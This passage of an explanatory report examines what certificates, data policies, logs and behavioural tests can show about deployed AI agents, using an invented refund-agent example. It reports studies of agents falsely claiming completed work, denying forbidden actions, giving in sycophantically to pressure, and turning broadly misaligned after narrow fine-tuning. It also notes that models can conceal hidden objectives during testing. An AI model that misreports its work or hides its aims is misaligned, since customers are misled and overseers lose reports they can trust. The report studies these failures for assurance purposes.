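# Evidence for how deployed AI agents behave, beyond certificates, data policies and logs

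## Behavioural claims and the evidence they need

An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it take steps and use tools to complete a task. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write code and handle payments. The people who buy, regulate or rely on agents want to know how they behave, including whether they flatter users, make things up or stray from instructions. Vendors usually give them documents and records, such as a conformity certificate, a data policy or logs. A conformity certificate is a statement that an organisation or product meets a named standard or legal requirement. A data policy is a stated rule on what data the vendor collects, keeps, filters or uses for training. Logs are the stored records of an agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs. All of these can be genuine and still not establish how an agent tends to behave, because that requires watching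 what it does across many situations.

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's messages, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund rules and can call a tool that instructs the payment provider to return the money. The vendor promises that the agent never tells a customer a refund was issued when none was. To back the promise, it supplies a certificate for how it manages AI development, a policy of not training on customers' chats, and signed logs of the agent's conversations. The shop has to work out whether any of this is relevant to the promise.

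### The deployed system

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It passes the model its instructions, runs its tool calls and usually writes its log. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines an agent as one model paired with one harness, where the harness controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when the episode ends. If the refund agent's harness drops the payment provider's error message before the model's next turn, even a model trained to be honest cannot detect that the refund failed. An assessment should therefore judge the deployed system, meaning a particular model version with the prompt, tools, memory and permissions it has in real use.

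The harness often makes a large difference to an agent's ability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of software tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. The evidence on conduct is more mixed. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models in five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank. A fixed program scored all 3,120 episodes from the actions the agents took. One model handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the bank's rules and 93.6% when a second copy of the same model reviewed its actions, which moved it from last place among the four to first. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference.

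However, the five harnesses' averages across the models ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%, and the test for whether harness effects differ between models fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Huyut also cites a larger study by David Gringras, in which the harness explained just 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. These findings are broadly compatible, because a small average effect can hide a large effect for a single pairing of model and harness, which is what the shop is buying.

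### Behaviour as a rate

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The refund agent can write "your refund has been issued", but the shop cares how often it writes this when no money has moved.

A behavioural property is a tendency of this sort, to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations. To put a number on it one has to fix a system version *v*, a behaviour *B* and a range of situations *D*, including how common each situation is. The behaviour rate is then:

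*r*(*v*, *B*, *D*) = the probability that *v* shows *B* in a situation drawn at random from *D*

Some made-up figures show how much each term matters. Suppose that 98% of the shop's refund conversations are ordinary and that in the other 2% the payment provider's system times out. Version 1 of the agent wrongly announces a refund in 0.2% of ordinary conversations and in 10% of time-outs. Its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 10%, or about 0.4%, which is about 400 misinformed customers in every 100,000 conversations.

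The rate changes if *D*, *B* or *v* changes. If *D* is a bad day, when 30% of conversations hit a time-out, the same agent with the same flaw has a rate of 3.1%. On a normal day, *B* could be widened to also cover "your refund is on its way" when nobody has ordered one. If version 1 does one or the other in 1% of ordinary conversations and 30% of time-outs, the rate is 1.6%. With the original *B* on a normal day, *v* could change so that the harness checks the payment ledger before the agent replies. If failures in time-outs then fall from 10% to 1%, the rate drops to 0.2%. A vendor could quote any of these as the agent's error rate.

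Measured rates of a behaviour can also vary widely between kinds of task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs and counted "false success", where an agent reports that it has completed a task but the database shows otherwise. The published counts work out at roughly one run in ten for airline and retail tasks, and one in 270 for telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customers could also check the state of the account, which may explain the gap, though Advani rightly draws no causal conclusion from a single domain.

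Changing *B* can change the result even within one set of transcripts. In Huyut's bank, agents claimed an action they had not taken in only 0.1% of episodes. Far more often, they carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer that they had not. This happened in 26% of the 287 episodes with a rule violation, or about 2.4% of all episodes. A vendor who counted only false claims of completion would therefore have reported almost no false statements. The exact rate is uncertain, because the scripted customer's second message presupposed a refusal and may have invited the denial.

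It is sensible to report the rate of a behaviour for each kind of situation along with the total, so that a buyer can reweight the rates for a different mix. The shop can use the total over its own mix of customers to work out how many of them will hear something false. That total becomes wrong when the mix of situations changes, as the time-out example shows. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reasonably argues that most existing measures of tendencies are mere aggregates, and proposes modelling the underlying disposition separately from the test items. Even rates reported by situation can go stale, as can any evaluation based on historical data, when an agent's environment keeps changing (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

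### Sycophancy, confabulation and drift

Sycophancy means favouring a user's views or self-image over accuracy or sound judgement. An agent can show it through its actions. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested a support agent that was allowed to change a customer's email address only after the system had confirmed the customer's identity. Simulated customers pushed for the change without valid verification. The small model Ministral 3B made the change in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those 58, the customer had first claimed some kind of authority.

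Confabulation means stating invented content as fact, including invented tool results or work that was not done. Advani gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated their reservation and refunded $686 to their card, when the database has no record of either. The refund vendor says its agent never does this.

Drift is movement away from intended or previously measured behaviour, within a task or between versions. When Huyut added eighty harmless entries of customer history to the agents' context, violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%, although the models and the bank's rules were unchanged. A shop that gives its refund agent access to past purchases has made a similar change, so its existing test result is for an earlier *v*.

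Sycophancy may cause drift within a task. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine and then had the user contradict each answer; average accuracy fell by 6.3 points. The models are now old. Despite the title, none had tools, so the result applies more to longer conversations than to agents.

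### Four kinds of claim

The refund vendor has made four claims to the shop, about different objects, and different facts would refute them.

| What the claim is about | The vendor's version | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's process | "We review every release before launch" (certificate) | One release that went live without the review |
| Its data | "We do not train on customers' chats" (data policy) | A customer's chat in a training set |
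| Its records | "Our logs are complete and unaltered" (signed logs) | A refund in the payment provider's ledger that is missing from the log, or an entry whose signature fails |
| The system's behaviour | "The agent never tells a customer a refund was issued when none was" | One such message, with no matching refund in a complete ledger |

The top three claims can all be true while the bottom one is false. The vendor may review every release and miss the flaw. It may keep every chat out of training and still ship a model that confabulates. A complete and authentic log may contain, word for word, the false sentence the agent sent to the customer. (Whether a log really is complete is a further problem, since the harness usually writes it.)

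A rule in the agent's instructions is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build customer-support agents from company documents and then ran 15,571 test conversations. Most failures happened in live conversation, even when the finished agent had the rule it needed.

"Never" is also vague until someone says what would count as a breach. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes that a claim is ready for checking only when it specifies the policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a decision rule. The vendor's promise might then become "Between 1 and 31 March, version 4.2 of the agent sent no message telling a customer that a refund had been issued unless the payment provider's ledger already showed that refund."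 The messages come from the shop's chat system and the ledger from the payment provider, so neither record depends on the agent's own account.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. It is contradicted if there is one authenticated exception. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one conformed, which is much harder to establish. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real agent, and it works best where a rule refers to plain facts such as a recipient or an amount. If a rule depends on meaning, such as whether "you're all set" tells the customer that a refund was issued, someone has to settle the question with written criteria before the count begins.

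How an agent behaved in the past also doesn't necessarily show how it tends to behave. A supported claim about March would establish that the agent made no false refund announcement that month. But if the payment provider had no time-outs in March, the shop would have learned very little about what the agent does when one occurs.

### Four levels of evidence

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, sort evidence by where researchers collect it. (Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does what people want.) Model-level evidence concerns what training has put into the model. Response-level evidence concerns single outputs to fixed inputs, such as whether an answer is true. Interaction-level evidence concerns a whole exchange, including whether the system asks for missing information, keeps track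 of what the user said and helps the user check the result. Deployment-level evidence concerns the system inside a real workflow, with its policies, oversight and users.

The argument for keeping these apart is that deployed behaviour is a function *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*) of the model's weights *M*, the scaffolding *S* (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and the context *C* (users, task, oversight). *M* and *S* together correspond to the version *v* above, and *C* shapes the range *D*. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical assistants built on identical weights. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies, a difference that testing the weights alone cannot reveal.

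Their audit examined which aspects of interaction existing benchmarks score. Two outside coders rated sixteen benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87). All sixteen scored 0 on verification support, meaning that none measured whether a system helps its user check its output. Fifteen scored 0 on process steerability, the user's control over how the system reaches its result. The exception, a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, scored 1. The gap in verification support is serious for the refund agent, because a customer told that a refund is coming cannot easily check for several days.

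The audit has limits, most of which Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge. Its dimensions come from research on human–computer interaction, its coders gave borderline cases the lower rating, and its sample is selective. It also dates from May. The newer tests by Huyut and by Devanathan and colleagues score executed actions and final account states, which is much closer to what the shop needs. Their customers are simulated, however, so the evidence stays at the interaction level.

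The second study tested three models under four scaffolds on fifteen medical, legal and technical prompts, producing 180 transcripts. The scaffolds were system prompts. One of them, the verification scaffold, told the model to state its uncertainty and assumptions and offer ways to check the answer. On prompts that left out needed details, it raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. Llama 4 Scout's highest score was 1.25, with no special scaffold, and it scored 0.50 with the verification scaffold.

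This is decent evidence that a scaffold that works on one model may do nothing for another. It is otherwise limited, because each average rests on twelve transcripts, the models had no tools, and part of the result is that one model followed an instruction to add caveats. Claude also added caveats almost as often to control prompts that already supplied full details. Huyut's experiment better supports judging model and harness together, since it used executed actions and had thirteen times as many cases per cell.

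Lower-level evidence can understate as well as overstate how well a system will behave in use. The rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues draw from their framework, that evidence at one level gives an upper bound for claims at higher levels, therefore seems wrong. In their own test, Claude scored far higher with the verification prompt than as a plain chatbot. Basta and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in 96 to 100% of conversations when the user pushed back, yet as a support agent with a clear policy it never changed an account without valid verification in 960 attempts.

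Their reporting template is more useful. It replaces the claim "model M is aligned" with a report of how model M, under scaffold S and in context C, scored on named dimensions, with "not measured" entered for any dimension that wasn't measured. The refund vendor would have to enter "not measured" in most rows. Its certificate and data policy provide no evidence at any of the four levels. Its signed logs come from deployment, but nobody has yet compared them with the payment provider's ledger.

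## What a conformity certificate attests

A conformity certificate records that somebody examined an object against a list of criteria and concluded that it met them. The refund vendor's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 on how an organisation manages its work with AI. The object examined was therefore the vendor's way of working, which involves the refund agent only as one of the things the vendor works on. Other schemes examine other objects, and a few test what an agent does.

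Zhao adapted the conditions for a checkable claim from ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work. Under that standard, an accountant asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. The claim "The vendor reviews every release" easily meets these conditions, because each review leaves a record. ISO/IEC 42001 has no criteria for what counts as misleading, so the claim "The agent does not mislead customers" does not meet them under that standard.

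### The path to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems. But the organisation picks the tests and pass marks, so two vendors can conform while one tolerates ten times as many false refund messages as the other. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard's focus as organisational practices and processes.

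Each certificate has a scope statement. According to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, the certificate held by Amazon's cloud business covers its AI management process for a specified set of services, and AWS's customers do not become certified by association. If the refund vendor had built its agent on a certified AWS service, the vendor would still need its own certificate. Even then, a scope such as "development of customer-support products" would not identify the agent version, prompt and tools the shop uses.

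The auditor then interviews staff and examines a sample of documents and records. Suppose the vendor put out 120 releases last year and skipped the review for six of them. An auditor who picks 20 releases at random has about a one-in-three chance of picking none of the six. A good auditor can do better, for instance by checking rushed releases first, but will still miss some skipped reviews.

More important for the shop, the auditor samples review records, risk assessments and minutes, not the agent's conversations. If the file contains a test report, the auditor can check that somebody ran the tests and acted on the results, but would not normally rerun the tests.

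The audit ends with either a finding that the management system conforms or a list of nonconformities for the vendor to correct. Neither outcome includes a measure of how often the agent behaves in a given way. The certificate runs on a three-year cycle with an annual surveillance audit, according to Limebear in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. If the vendor replaced the agent's model a dozen times in those three years, the certificate would reasonably stay valid because the management system would be the same.

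### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a service company's controls over its systems and data, following rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountants give an opinion on the design of those controls on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. A Type 2 report lists the tests and any failures, so it gives a buyer more information than an ISO certificate does.

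Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a vendor can add other categories. The one closest to the vendor's promise is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The accountants might test a control such as a nightly comparison of refund orders with payments. That control would catch an order that was never paid, but it would miss a chat message announcing a refund that nobody had ordered, because there would be no order to compare. Limebear says SOC 2 covers infrastructure and processes, not AI behaviour.

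### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed this duty. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

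For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses itself with no outsider involved, under a procedure the Act calls internal control. It checks that its quality-management system and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements, and that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

A notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, mainly assesses some biometric systems and products whose own safety laws already require one. It examines the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, which can produce evidence of how the system behaves. The certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

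Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It sets no number, but the provider has to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. These stated figures are probably the most useful part for a buyer, since somebody else can try to reproduce them. Article 17 requires a quality-management system with written procedures, including what tests the provider runs before, during and after development, and how often. A provider could follow such procedures fully without ever testing for the behaviour a particular buyer cares about.

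Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards are late, and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the extended deadlines are meant to leave time for them. A draft standard on quality management for the Act, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025.

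ISO/IEC 42001 has become a European standard, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026, but adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act. AIQI also notes that the standard serves a different purpose from the Act, which is concerned with individual systems and product safety.

This procedure does not apply to the refund agent, because Annex III does not include handling refunds for a shop. If the vendor advertises the agent as "EU AI Act compliant", the claim can only refer to lighter duties, such as telling customers that they are talking to an AI.

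### Schemes that test behaviour

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme specifically for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also sells insurance for agents. The July 2026 text of the standard accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board. That text requires several kinds of testing by outside experts. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

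| Requirement | What the testers evaluate | Example for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| D002 | Hallucinated outputs | It reports a refund that never happened |
| D004 | Tool calls that are unauthorised, reach restricted information or exceed the agent's scope | It pays a refund that the shop's rules forbid |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, including bias, high-risk advice and deception | It hides a customer's right to a refund |
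| C011 | Out-of-scope outputs | It gives medical advice |
| C012 | Further high-risk outputs listed in the risk taxonomy | Anything the vendor has added to the list |
| B001 | Resistance to adversarial inputs | It obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's message |

The standard requires all of these tests at least once a quarter. The list doesn't include sycophancy or drift, although repeated tests could reveal a change between versions if the test scenarios stay the same. The standard also requires vendors to decide which changes need formal approval, and one of its examples is a 10% change in test performance. A threshold that large could miss an increase in a rare failure. If the share of conversations with a false refund message doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, accuracy would fall only from 99.6% to 99.2%.

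The standard sets no numerical pass mark for any of the tests. For hallucinations, it requires a report with the risks tested, the method, the findings and a record of remediation, as the summary in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* also shows. An agent that invented a refund in 5% of tests could satisfy the wording of D002 if the vendor documented the result and tracked the repair. AIUC reviews the material before it issues a certificate and might well refuse in such a case, but a buyer cannot tell from the standard which results AIUC would reject.

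Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but gives no count of failures. The tests are adversarial simulations based on real incidents, so even the full results would only show how often the agents fail under deliberate pressure. That can differ a great deal from how often they fail across a shop's ordinary mix of conversations.

According to Schellman, an accredited auditor for the scheme, the AIUC team first helps the vendor fix gaps, then runs the technical tests, and the audit comes last. Fixing problems before a test is good for customers, but here the tester has helped prepare the system it tests. A buyer should ask whether the reported failure rates were measured before or after any repairs.

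AIUC's submission includes a hypothetical case in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The suggested evidence includes transaction limits, tool-call records and a D004 test. The shop is worried instead that the agent will say it has issued a refund when no money has moved. An agent could pass every D004 test and still do this, because the false message involves no tool call. This failure belongs under D002, or better under C012, where the vendor can describe it exactly.

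Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework and software toolkit for companies to use on their own systems. The original toolkit has technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability, and covers other principles with questions about process. In 2025 Singapore published a draft starter kit for applications built on language models, covering hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. AI Verify gives buyers a common method without a pass mark, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides when to test.

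In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) nevertheless rate AI Verify as the best of seven governance regimes at matching claims to evidence. They argue that behavioural tests are sufficient for bounds on bias or robustness, but cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. The refund promise, however, is about visible messages, so people can count false ones without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

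### Permission certificates

The term "behavior certificate" has a quite different meaning in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025), a proposed security framework in which a machine-readable certificate lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use. Software loads the certificate alongside the agent and enforces it while the agent runs. The developer can supply the certificate, or the organisation using the agent can inspect the agent and sign its own certificate.

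For the refund agent, such a file might permit the refund tool, allow read-only access to orders and forbid everything else. If the enforcement works, the agent cannot delete an order even if it tries. This is a stronger guarantee than any test result could give, but it covers only actions that pass through the enforced interface. The agent also has to be able to write to customers, and permission to send messages does not prevent it from sending false ones.

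Neelou and colleagues themselves compare the certificates to access policies in Amazon's cloud, and warn that a misconfigured one can create a false sense of security. "Permission certificate" would have been a better name. As Zhao puts it, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but establishing what it did requires a record of the run.

### Whether certificates inform buyers

Even if nobody tested the agent, a certificate could still be a useful signal to the extent that careful vendors are more likely to hold one than careless vendors. Suppose half of all vendors are careful. If 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones get certified, then 75% of certified vendors are careful, and a buyer has reason to trust a certified vendor more. But careless vendors may want a certificate more, since they have less other evidence to offer. If 60% of careful vendors and 80% of careless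 ones get certified, only 43% of certified vendors are careful, and a buyer would do better to pick a vendor without a certificate.

Certification is open to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy applicants are the most eager to be certified. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared website certifications with independent data on the safety of the sites. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. Edelman's figure is for websites of the 2000s and cannot be applied to AI agents, but a certification scheme for agents could have the same problem if its requirements are easy to meet. Running the same behavioural tests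 on certified and uncertified agents would help show whether it does.

Audits can also miss a fault when nobody examines the product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, assessed its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that the assessor made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 and neither inspected the business records nor had the implants examined. The court found no general duty to make such checks unless there were signs of a problem. This is an extreme case because the manufacturer was committing fraud, and EU law on medical devices has since introduced unannounced audits. But an honest vendor's quality system can also miss a bad product if neither the vendor nor the assessor looks for the fault.

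Financial incentives in certification add to the concern. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the vendor chooses its auditor and has wide discretion over what counts as the agent, while AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. This is a fair point, but its strength depends on how those losses are split between AIUC and other insurers, and on customers making claims. Many people who hear a false refund message will just complain to the shop.

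Process certificates still have some value. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 US industrial facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, cut their pollution emissions more than the others. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, just as ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error rates, so better management seems able to improve results that the standard does not specify. The size of the effect is uncertain because companies that were already improving may have been more likely to seek certification.

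The same effect is plausible for AI, because a vendor that has to assess risks before each release is more likely to think of payment time-outs, test for them and find the flaw. This raises the chance of good behaviour by an unknown amount. But good preparation is not enough on its own. The agents tested by Devanathan and colleagues had rules in their instructions and still broke them in conversation.

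The case for certificates is stronger when the scheme includes tests. An AIUC-1 report is behavioural evidence, but only about the version tested, the scenarios used and the quarter in which the testers ran them. Seth and Sankarapu, who criticise behavioural assurance for the gravest risks, accept that it is often adequate for narrower properties of moderate consequence. It may well be adequate for false refund messages, for example, provided that somebody has tested for them.

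### What the shop could conclude

The shop can conclude from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that an auditor found the vendor's management of AI satisfactory within a stated scope. This is a modest reason to expect that the vendor looks for problems and corrects them. The shop cannot tell from the certificate whether the false-refund rate is one in a hundred or one in a million.

An AIUC-1 certificate would be a better start, but the shop would also need the report behind it. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent, gives buyers the same advice and warns that the certificate usually covers specific products and is no guarantee. The shop should check that the report covers its own version, prompt and payment tool. It should then look for how many test scenarios included a failed refund, and in how many of those the agent announced the refund anyway.

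If the report has no such scenarios, the shop can ask the vendor to add "announces a refund that the payment ledger does not show" to its risk taxonomy. The quarterly C012 tests would then cover it. The shop should also agree with the vendor on a maximum failure rate, since the standard doesn't set one.

AIUC itself accepts that a provider's certificate does not establish that a particular deployment is properly configured and controlled. It lists a new model version, a new system prompt, new tools and a different customer population among the changes that should prompt a fresh assessment. The shop's configuration may differ from the tested one in several of these ways on the first day.

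## What a data policy says about behaviour

The term "data policy" covers two sets of rules. One concerns users' data: how long a vendor keeps conversations, who can read them and whether the vendor trains models on them. The other concerns training data: where it came from, how the developer filtered it and what the developer documents about it. The refund vendor's promise not to train on customers' chats is a rule about users' data that also excludes one possible source of training data.

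### Rules on users' data

An auditor can check a data policy's rules against access records, deletion jobs and the inputs to training runs. If the vendor follows them, a model should not memorise one customer's address and repeat it in another customer's chat, which is a good reason to want the policy.

A strict data policy can make it harder to find out how often the agent announces refunds that never happened. If the vendor deletes chats after 30 days, nobody can count the false refund messages from two months ago. A vendor that never trains on customers' chats also can't improve the next version by training it on the conversations in which its agent failed.

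The policy's ban on training on chats removes one possible cause of sycophancy, since a model trained on what users say may learn to please them. But the ban might not cover users' thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI used similar ratings in training the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. The shop should ask about both chats and ratings.

### Records of training data

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers the main public datasets, the web domains the provider scraped most, whether it trained on users' interactions, and which AI models generated any synthetic data, but not the exact mix of data. Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the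 middle of which spans 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (word fragments).

The Commission designed the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, so omitting behaviour is not a flaw. The questions on user data also leave out customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, which is a more awkward gap for a buyer. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset, and a vendor might well use it to adapt a model to handle refunds.

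The published summaries are also poor. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No summary listed the specific websites its provider had scraped.

Better summaries would help but would not solve the shop's problem. In the fine-tuning experiments below, researchers had every example they added to a model and still had to test the model to learn how the examples had changed it.

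### A friendlier tone and more errors

A vendor might reasonably want a customer-service agent to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training for warmth affects models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations.

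The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user also stated a wrong belief ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the gap grew to 11 points. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points, and some fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the warm models' extra mistakes.

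An inspector reading the warm dataset might have noticed a lot of validating language, but could not have predicted from it how many more errors the models would make. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would not have helped much either, because four of the five models scored about the same as before.

The models date from 2024, and a developer with a more elaborate training process may avoid the trade-off. But Ibrahim and colleagues also found a smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy when they put the warmth instructions in the system prompt instead. A vendor could add such instructions to a refund agent's system prompt without changing its training data.

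### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes it more likely to give answers that people or other models rate highly, and some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned and on the training that follows.

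Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned (for example, asserting that AIs should enslave humans), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. They call the effect emergent misalignment, and it was stronger with the newer GPT-4.1, where about 50% of answers were misaligned.

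Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The answers were identical in both cases, so a record of the answers alone could not have distinguished them. The researchers suggest that a model generalises from the intent that the examples seem to imply.

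Models trained like that control group can also give misaligned answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, gave GPT-4.1 the same educational training and then worded the test questions like the training requests. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, though GPT-4o's stayed at 0.3%.

They also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mix. An inspector who knew the exact proportions would probably have expected far more misaligned answers in ordinary conversation, and a much bigger difference between the two mixes under the Python prompt.

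Later training changed the outcome again. A GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and 0.41% of its answers with the coding prompt were misaligned. The training record would still include the insecure code, so a buyer who read it would overestimate the risk.

The result also depends partly on the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A complete list of the fine-tuning examples would not include this information.

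No honest vendor would train on data like this, and Betley and colleagues accept that their questions may not predict practical harm. The experiments show that the link between data and behaviour is indirect, but they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is in products.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, after filtering it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a trait can survive the filter, an effect they call subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They threw out any completion that broke the number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The fresh copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up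 from 12%.

Misalignment spread in the same way. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and anything a judge model (a language model that grades text against written criteria) rated suspicious, which left 44% of the solutions. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on these gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

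The effect appeared only when both models started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if two networks start out identical, a small training step in which the first imitates the second will almost always move the first towards the second's trait, whatever the training data. The proof does not establish how large the effect is in practice.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. In the open-weight models tested, transmission was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a copy that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used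 in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

This is good evidence that subliminal learning is unreliable in small open models, but the title is probably too strong, because Cloud and colleagues got their main results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how the service works, while Ibrahim and colleagues, who also used it, state that it trains all the weights. If it does, LoRA cannot explain Cloud and colleagues' main results.

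In a data policy, "we filtered the data" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. It also matters which model wrote the data, and the Commission asks for this information in its template.

### Following sycophancy through training

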